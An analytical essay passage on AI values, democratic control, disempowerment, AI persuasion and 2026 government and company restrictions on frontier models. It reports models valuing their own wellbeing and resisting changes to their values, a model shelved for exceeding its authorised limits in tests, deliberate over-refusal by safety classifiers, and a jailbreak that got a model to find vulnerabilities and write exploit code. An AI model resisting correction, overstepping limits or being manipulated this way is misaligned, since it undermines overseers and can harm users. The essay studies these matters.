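Evidence about the values of present models comes mostly from asking them to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers reversed the order of the options to cancel any habit of choosing the first. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and assumed that the chance of choosing *x* over *y* was

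Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If one set of values predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

Larger models were more coherent, and for the largest ones, cycles like the one in the voting example appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Some of the values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of lives and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The models' political views were similar and leaned left. Larger models disliked outcomes in which their own values changed, a preference that would be bad for corrigibility, but they also tended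 to dislike gaining power by force.

Khan and colleagues dispute the finding about lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with no neutral point, and it favoured some countries. When they added "no preference" to the scale, it chose that every time. The forced choice may therefore have created much of the apparent bias. The neutral answer isn't conclusive either, since training may have taught the model to give it regardless of what its other choices imply. But a preference that disappears when a neutral option is available is weak evidence of a settled goal. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) similarly found that different phrasings of a moral question produce inconsistent answers.

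*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) makes it even harder to treat these answers as fixed values. The study collected over 1.2 million choices from five models while changing the task around the question, such as from writing a news article to writing a Reddit post. The models' values kept broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most advanced model tested, was the most sensitive to context when ranking countries.

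Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. In 51.2% of comparisons, judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons. The models did worse work for plainly harmful causes, so the purpose of a task can affect them. But they showed no sign of working towards the outcomes they claimed to prefer.

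These results weaken the claim that present models have coherent goals that oppose the public's. They are much weaker evidence about agents that pursue a task for weeks, or about a superintelligence. The instability is also a problem for democratic control, because voters who approved of a model's values in one setting would not know what it would do in another.

### Who writes the rules?

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to give a model the public's values. They built a simulated citizens' assembly, using American census data to create profiles of citizens and a language model to generate their responses. They then trained a small open-weights model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the assembly's preferences. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held back from training. The experiment shows that developers can move a model's stated preferences towards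 a chosen target. But this target may not have matched the public's values, because no citizen took part and evidence from Khan and colleagues suggests that models are poor stand-ins for real populations.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained one model on the resulting "public constitution" and another on rules its staff had written. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in tests and otherwise performed about as well. The project built the public constitution from statements with broad support, so the document mostly avoided questions that divided the public.

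In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed some rules where they differed. It also decided which proposed changes to leave out.

Company employees still wrote the main rulebooks in use in 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the main author of the constitution the company published for Claude in January, and OpenAI's staff maintain the Model Spec. The rules may be good. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. But the public cannot vote to change the rules. A company that consults people and then decides for itself is doing roughly what the AI did with the coal plant, though customers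 can leave and legislatures can overrule the company.

### Gradual disempowerment

The public could also lose control without any AI disobeying its owner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because nothing works without human labour. They describe how automation could weaken this second source of influence over the state:

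1. A state needs its citizens' work, taxes and military service. Educated workers and willing soldiers make it stronger, so it has a reason to build schools and extend rights.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies and countries that keep using people fall behind those that don't.
3. Taxes on AI companies' profits replace taxes on wages, so the state depends less on its citizens being productive.
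4. AI replaces police officers, soldiers and officials, who could have refused to carry out an order.
5. Strikes and protests then put less pressure on the state, and taking away people's rights costs it less.
6. Companies that gained from automation use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 70 of them from taxes on people's wages and spending. If people refused to work or pay, it could lose 70% of its revenue. If it later collects 300 units, with only 20 from people, the same refusal would cost it less than 7%. People might be richer by then, but they would have lost most of their leverage, as they do in Mohseni's model when AI no longer depends on them.

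Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have little influence over a much larger AI economy. This could meet the no-loss standard of coexistence but not the control standard. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs and may not survive. In this account, every AI may do what its owner asks and the outcome may still match nobody's goals, so making each system obedient is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

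People who argue that governments answer to their citizens because they depend on them economically point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Politicians also court pensioners, who do little paid work, because they vote. And being needed doesn't guarantee rights, since plantation owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved. Institutions matter as well as economic dependence.

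A defender could reply that Norway and its pensioners still rely on a state staffed by people, and that no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens. That is true, but it means there is no direct evidence of what would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, identifies another weak point, the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters would probably notice mass unemployment while their votes still counted, and they could tax AI, take a share of its ownership or slow its development. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but whether it takes hold depends on whether people act before they lose their leverage.

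### Persuading the voters

Voting protects people less if an AI can change what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. AI shifted their ratings more than any group of human persuaders in the study did.

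| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. AI also increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers increased them by about 7 pence.

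The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were paid volunteers who chose to talk to a stranger, and most voters will not spend 14 minutes reading a campaign's messages. A shift of a few points on an agreement scale also doesn't necessarily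 change how people vote.

A single conversation is therefore unlikely to decide an election. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and the study did not test what years of such conversations would do. If a superintelligence wanted to keep control of a power grid, it might be able to win the referendum by persuading voters. The democratic procedure would then remain in place but lose much of its value.

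AI persuasion could also help democracy. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could give small charities and campaign groups the kind of advocacy that only rich organisations can afford, and it could leave voters better informed if its claims were accurate. If all sides used equally good systems, their effects might partly cancel out. Even then, AI companies could decide which positions their systems would argue for.

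## Why might governments suppress powerful AI or take it over?

A government might want to control powerful AI because it fears the AI, fears the people who could use it, or wants the AI for itself. The sceptic mentions fear of the AI's goals and desire for its military power. At least three other motives matter, and they don't all lead to the same policy.

### Five motives

Military advantage is the simplest motive. A government that expects AI to decide wars wants to have the best model for its own forces and keep it from its rivals, so it has no reason to support a ban that would bind its own forces. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June directive that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and orders agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. By then, the National Security Agency was reportedly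 using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026).

States also claim a monopoly on force within their borders. Anton Leicht writes in *Locked Down* (August 2026) that early states disarmed warlords and aristocrats, and that later ones kept their monopoly by taking over each powerful new technology, such as tanks and missiles. An AI that let anyone with a laptop attack a power grid would threaten that monopoly, and so would a company that owned a superintelligence, even if it sold nothing. This motive appeals to parts of the left as well as to security officials. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. This is an objection to private ownership, so it would not apply to a state-owned superintelligence.

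Governments might restrict powerful AI because they fear misuse by criminals, terrorists and careless users. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026). A hospital can use the same ability to find flaws in its own network before an attacker does. A total ban would prevent this use too, so fear of misuse usually leads to rules about who may use a model. It is also the main motive for forbidding open weights, since anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards by further training.

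A government that seriously feared losing control of AI, whoever owned it, would have a reason to stop everyone from building it, including its own army. Some AI companies now ask for partial restrictions. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports.

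Economic and political interests are less clear. In June President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, and his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses his supporters of hypocrisy for welcoming such stakes after years of calling their opponents socialists. Companies have interests too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb costs that would put small ones out of business. Financial interests mostly favor keeping AI on sale, since a banned product generates no dividends or tax revenue.

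### A ban or a secret programme?

A minister could describe either a ban on powerful AI or a secret programme to build it as "bringing AI under control". For anyone worried about the AI itself, the two are opposites, because in a secret programme the government would build the dangerous system, probably in a hurry and with fewer outsiders able to spot mistakes.

Supporters of a state programme can reply that it would reduce the number of projects. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 2% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. If these chances are independent, the risk that at least one company loses control is about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). A single state project with the same 2% chance would cut that risk by nearly four-fifths. But if haste and secrecy raised the state project's chance to 12%, the country would be safer with the five companies. Supporters and critics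 disagree about whether a state project would be more careful than a company.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards that include risk thresholds that halt development, a protected channel for dissenting staff, and a board of technical experts with legal authority to refuse a new training run. Above all, the project's leaders would have to be able to give up the race if they found that they could not build AGI safely. That would be hard for a programme whose purpose was to win. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Officials who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on such a programme would be reluctant to recommend stopping it.

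### From testing to prohibition

Governments can control AI in many ways without owning it.

| Form of control | What the government does | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Examines a finished model, with or without the power to block it | All four senses of openness |
| Licensing | Requires permission to train or release a model | Private development and sale by licence holders |
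| Approval of users | Decides who may use a model | Private development and published research |
| Soft nationalisation | Directs private companies through contracts, orders and oversight | Private ownership and sale of some models |
| Single state-run project | Gathers researchers and chips in one programme and keeps others out | Weaker models and some civilian uses |
| Prohibition | Forbids anyone to build systems above a set level | AI below that level |

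In June 2026 the United States adopted the lightest of these, a request that companies can refuse. An executive order asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

The Cairo Review expects Washington to move towards heavier control by degrees. The government would begin by demanding information, then gain a say over training and release, and then tie the companies to classified work. Four kinds of event could speed this up:

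- a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, especially if its developer admits that general release would be unsafe
- officials learn about a major training run too late, or can't evaluate the result themselves
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access
- China makes a breakthrough, or pairs frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

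A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning.

The table orders the measures from lightest to heaviest for companies. A government gains power with each step from testing to a state-run project, but it would have to give up some of that power to accept a ban that also applied to its own laboratories. Growing state control is therefore poor evidence that a ban is coming.

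### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains those that matter for AI:

- Information: the president can require companies to report on their work. President Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI developers disclose training runs and safety tests, under an order that Trump later revoked.
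- Priority: the government can put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders. Defence agencies do this regularly.
- Compelled contracts and allocation: the president can make a company accept work, and can decide who receives scarce materials, services and facilities. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government's legal position depends on what it demands. It could clearly demand to be served before other customers. It might be able to demand Claude without the contractual limits, but a court would have to decide whether that was the same product on new terms or a product Anthropic doesn't sell. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the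 allocation power slightly favours the government on that question. An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and companies can normally refuse orders for things they don't supply. The order might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

The president could even use the allocation power to ban large training runs outside the state, in effect, without a vote in the legislature. If the country had enough advanced chips for ten such runs and the president assigned nine and a half runs' worth to a state project, nobody else could complete one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but that lawyers dispute whether it would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

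Threats can work even when their legal basis is doubtful. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act does not let a president choose a company's boss, but one official said the government could make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to make the Act a general tool of economic intervention.

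Under US export-control law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department inform a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that could help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to firms that sell chip technology to China, according to Just Security, an online law journal. On 12 June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic. The letter required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to its Mythos or Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Although the rule covered only foreigners, Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

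The order's legal basis was weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, one of the regulations the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners everywhere. The regulations also exempt software that its makers have distributed widely. That exemption seems to fit published weights better than a model kept on its owner's computers, so export law may be weakest against publishing weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

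Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing the application would harm national security. Disobeying the order can lead to prison, and inventors who comply can claim compensation. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An order could keep a new chip design or training method out of public view. But if a company treats its methods as trade secrets and never applies for a patent, the office has no application on which to base an order. The Act is also designed to prevent disclosure rather than to stop a company from training a model.

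None of these three laws clearly lets a president forbid an American company from training a superintelligence with American staff on its own chips. A new law would probably need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Courts can also limit what officials do under existing law. In August 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic on constitutional and procedural grounds, though in September an appeals court upheld another, according to Harris and Cho.

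### How China's controls differ

The Chinese government has less need for emergency powers because it already supervises its AI companies closely. Developers must register their models. The state can also review a company's security, decide how much computing power it receives, direct state-owned customers to it and give it informal instructions through the Communist Party. Because the government can already get most of what it wants from these companies, it would gain little by owning them. The Cairo Review calls this kind of control "state steering" and says it makes formal seizure less likely.

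Seizure could also do harm, because a ministry that took over a laboratory might lose the people who made it valuable. China's leading AI companies depend on young engineers, commercial customers and contact with researchers abroad. Official policy also favours wide use of AI, with a national plan, "AI Plus", that aims to spread it through industry, services and government.

Beijing might go further if a company with an indispensable model resisted guidance, if there were a serious accident, a political crisis or an American breakthrough, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. Even then, the Cairo Review expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any change of ownership. It warns that Chinese officials may gradually stifle their companies, while American officials may leave theirs alone until a crisis and then improvise. Each government may also mistake the other's supervision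 for a weapons programme and tighten its own control in response.

### The forecast of a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state takeover in *IV. The Project*, an essay in his 2024 online series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to improve until leading scientists and officials agreed that superintelligence was near. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would persuade the doubters. The US government would then conclude that no start-up could protect the model weights from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

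He expected the companies to "voluntarily" merge their work in a joint venture with the government, and did not expect soldiers to occupy OpenAI's offices. The government's relationship with the companies would resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He gave the start of the project as "late 26/27/28".

| What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration | It has happened, with the July break-in at Hugging Face |
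| A sombre, frightened mood in Washington by about 2026 or 2027 | Mixed: concern has grown in Congress, but the president opposes binding rules |
| A decisive role for national-security officials | Partly: they have more influence, but do not run the companies |
| A merger of the leading laboratories | No: they have signed a joint safety accord but still compete |
| Trillions of dollars from Congress | No |
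| Core researchers at a secure site | No public sign of it |

The clearest evidence in his favour is the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the Director of National Intelligence leads it with other officials, including the Pentagon's chief technology officer. But its stated tasks are to coordinate with the government and consult industry and the public, not to build AGI. According to Ya Libnan, there were no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight in September.

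His forecast runs to the end of 2028, and it will have failed if the companies are still separate and selling their best models then. It is too early to call it wrong, and the atomic bomb project he compares it to also started slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941. A small programme could also exist in secret, though a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be hard to hide.

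Even if the forecast is correct, it supports only part of the sceptic's conclusion. Aschenbrenner expects the state to keep the military uses of superintelligence, but he also expects companies to develop civilian ones once the most dangerous period is over. Boeing similarly built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

Leicht describes a more gradual path to a more lasting result. Officials start with no legal authority and tell companies that they would like a say in decisions that affect security. The companies agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own products alarm them. The officials first ask whether people can strip the safeguards from open weights. Later they ask harder questions, such as whether a paying customer could trick a closed model into misbehaving or a spy could steal it from a data centre. A company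 can honestly answer only that these things are unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy an intelligence official.

Leicht also explains why such a lockdown might last. The printing press spread because no ruler was strong enough to stop it, but AI depends on large data centres and scarce chips that a modern state can monitor. A government with the best AI could use it to detect rival projects and keep its lead. He regards some form of lockdown as inevitable and wants to divide the power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside bodies.

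Leicht's account of the early stages fits 2026 well, but the prediction that government control will keep tightening is less certain. He observes that officials often partly reverse their interventions, and that the government needs the companies to prosper because the stock market and the country's strategic lead depend on them. Stopping the companies' sales would therefore put both at risk.

### The case against nationalisation

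Critics of Aschenbrenner replied in 2024 that AI might be more like electricity than the atomic bomb. Every tank factory needs electricity, but no government has had to make it secret. States usually leave the early stages of production open and guard the last few, such as designing a particular bomber. If a general AI model needs secret data and special tools before it becomes a weapon, the state can protect the data and tools and let everyone buy the model.

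The strength of this reply depends on how much work it takes to turn the model into a weapon. Hacking has required little such work, since Mythos could find and exploit software flaws without a secret military component. But the public can still use Fable, its more heavily safeguarded counterpart. The electricity comparison therefore still partly holds where a developer can sell a safer version and keep the weights private.

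Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, gives more practical objections in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026). He points out that foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading laboratories, and a secret programme might be unable to employ them. Private investors might not fund it, and taxpayers who already dislike data centres would not want to pay for them. He adds that a country gains from AI only if firms throughout its economy can use it. Ball also opposes a single licensing agency, arguing that no one body could understand every risk from such a general technology and that lobbyists would try to capture the agency.

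His point about foreign staff proved accurate within two months, when the June letter cut off some of Anthropic's own employees. But this problem did not stop the government from sending the letter. Officials can ignore such a problem or fail to foresee it, and a programme could make exceptions for valuable scientists. Fermi, for example, was an Italian citizen for most of his time on the Manhattan Project.

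The objection about cost is stronger, but it applies to state ownership rather than state control. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of national income, or roughly $100 billion a year at today's scale, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would cost as much as ten years of such spending. Under soft nationalisation, however, investors would still pay for the data centres, while officials would decide who could use the systems running in them.

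The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also appeals to history, observing that every major technological revolution has led to calls for far-reaching political control. This is a fair warning against assuming that such calls will succeed, but it has less force when the technology's own makers are among those making them. The Cairo Review notes that each time a company's leaders compare AI to a nuclear weapon, they strengthen the government's case for treating it like one.

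Events so far support the critics on ownership and Leicht on influence. The companies remain private, and Ball's argument about the value of wide use helps explain why the public can still buy frontier models. But Ball does not expect a hands-off policy to last. A government that wants the economic gains but fears the most dangerous abilities can let companies sell a filtered model to everyone and an unfiltered one to approved users, without taking over the companies. This compromise works only if the weights stay on the companies' computers, so open weights are the form of openness most at risk.

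## How far have governments and companies restricted powerful AI so far?

In 2026 the American government and the leading AI companies all restricted powerful models. They mostly limited who could use a finished model, and several of these limits ended within weeks. Only a few measures affected how quickly a company could build its next model. The table lists the main cases, along with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that set a precedent for the later ones.

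| Case | Who acted | What they restricted | Main reason | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI | Weights of the larger versions | Fake news and spam | Nine months | OpenAI published all the weights |
| Claude in the armed forces (2026) | Pentagon | Military business with Anthropic | Anthropic's limits on military use | From March | Courts blocked one measure and upheld another |
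| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic | Public access | Skill at hacking | About two months | Anthropic sold a filtered version, Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access, which in practice meant everyone's | A way round Fable's safeguards | 18 days | Fable returned to the public and Mythos to approved users |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Public access | Skill at hacking | 13 days | Public release |
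| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | Full hacking abilities | OpenAI's own danger threshold | No end date | OpenAI sold a version that refuses advanced requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | Planned public release | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | Shelved | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| White House accord (September) | President Trump and six companies | Nothing directly | General safety | No fixed term | Some outside evaluation |
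| Anthropic's slowdown (November) | Anthropic | Training, release and use in research | Time for safety work | At least six weeks for training | Too early to tell |

### Companies that held back their own models

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. It withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August while watching for misuse. Two recent graduates published their own copy of the largest model that August, which showed that withholding a model achieves little once other people can build it. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 wrote poorly by later standards, and critics still cite the episode as an example of exaggerated fear.

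OpenAI sold access to its next flagship model, GPT-3, without publishing the weights, and companies have offered most of the leading American models the same way since. This is the most lasting restriction on open weights, and companies chose it without any government requiring it. They had commercial as well as safety reasons, since a competitor could run a published model without paying for it.

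Anthropic went further in April 2026 and did not let the public use Claude Mythos Preview, even for a fee. It invited partners to use the model to look for flaws in their own software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme grew from about 50 partners to about 200 firms by early June, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 9 June Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to everyone. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

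Better filters made the change possible. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the model's answers. If a request looks like hacking, the classifiers block it and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who slips just past the filter should reach only harmless material. As a result, ordinary programmers sometimes can't get help with a routine bug.

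In September Anthropic again paired a public model, Fable 5.1, with one restricted to vetted partners, Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already limited a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved users in the spring. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. It gave a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities and sold a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

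These cases all concern what a user might do with a model, whereas the concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Of all the cases in the table, this is the closest to the sceptic's fear about an AI's own goals, and the developer itself acted on it. OpenAI still released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

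### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The Commerce Department sent its letter on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass the model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. An official told Axios that the administration sent the letter after it failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check who was a foreigner. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It thought a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

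Anthropic later published its own account of what the Amazon researchers had found. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere almost everything the order kept from them.

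Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so outsiders with the same prompts could repeat the test. A defender of the order could also say that officials had to act before they knew how far the technique would go, since a jailbreak that reveals a harmless bug might reveal a dangerous one within days. That would justify a short suspension while experts checked, but it is a weaker reason for one lasting 18 days.

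The department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

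The two sides had no agreed test for when a jailbreak is bad enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability.

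The case supports one part of the sceptic's argument, because officials made a leading model unavailable worldwide in one evening without a new law. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to the mere use of a model. But the government used this power to obtain better filters and closer cooperation, then let the company resume sales, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to suppress the technology.

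### Approval customer by customer

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, news emerged that the White House offices responsible for national cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

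OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 organisations the next day. It sent names to the government, which replied with feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In a staff memo obtained by The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

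OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reports that Altman didn't say what the changes were. Altman thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

US officials had no formal licensing system for AI. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June sets up voluntary testing and credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird says the order expressly disclaims any authority to require permission for developing or distributing a model. But ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners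 to use Fable, and within the month officials were vetting OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI says it took part voluntarily, and that may be true in law, but its main rival had just lost its two best products after turning down a similar request. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Jonathan Iwry, a legal scholar at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that the government was creating a "backdoor licensing regime". Because there are no published criteria and no appeal, officials could make a company they disliked wait longer than a competitor with an equally dangerous model, and the company would have trouble proving unfair treatment.

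But the 13-day delay was short. Companies often stagger launches for their own reasons, and OpenAI used the time for further testing. If the same process took six months, the public would be using models well behind those inside the laboratory. The harm from such control depends on how long officials take and how fairly they choose, and in June no law constrained either.

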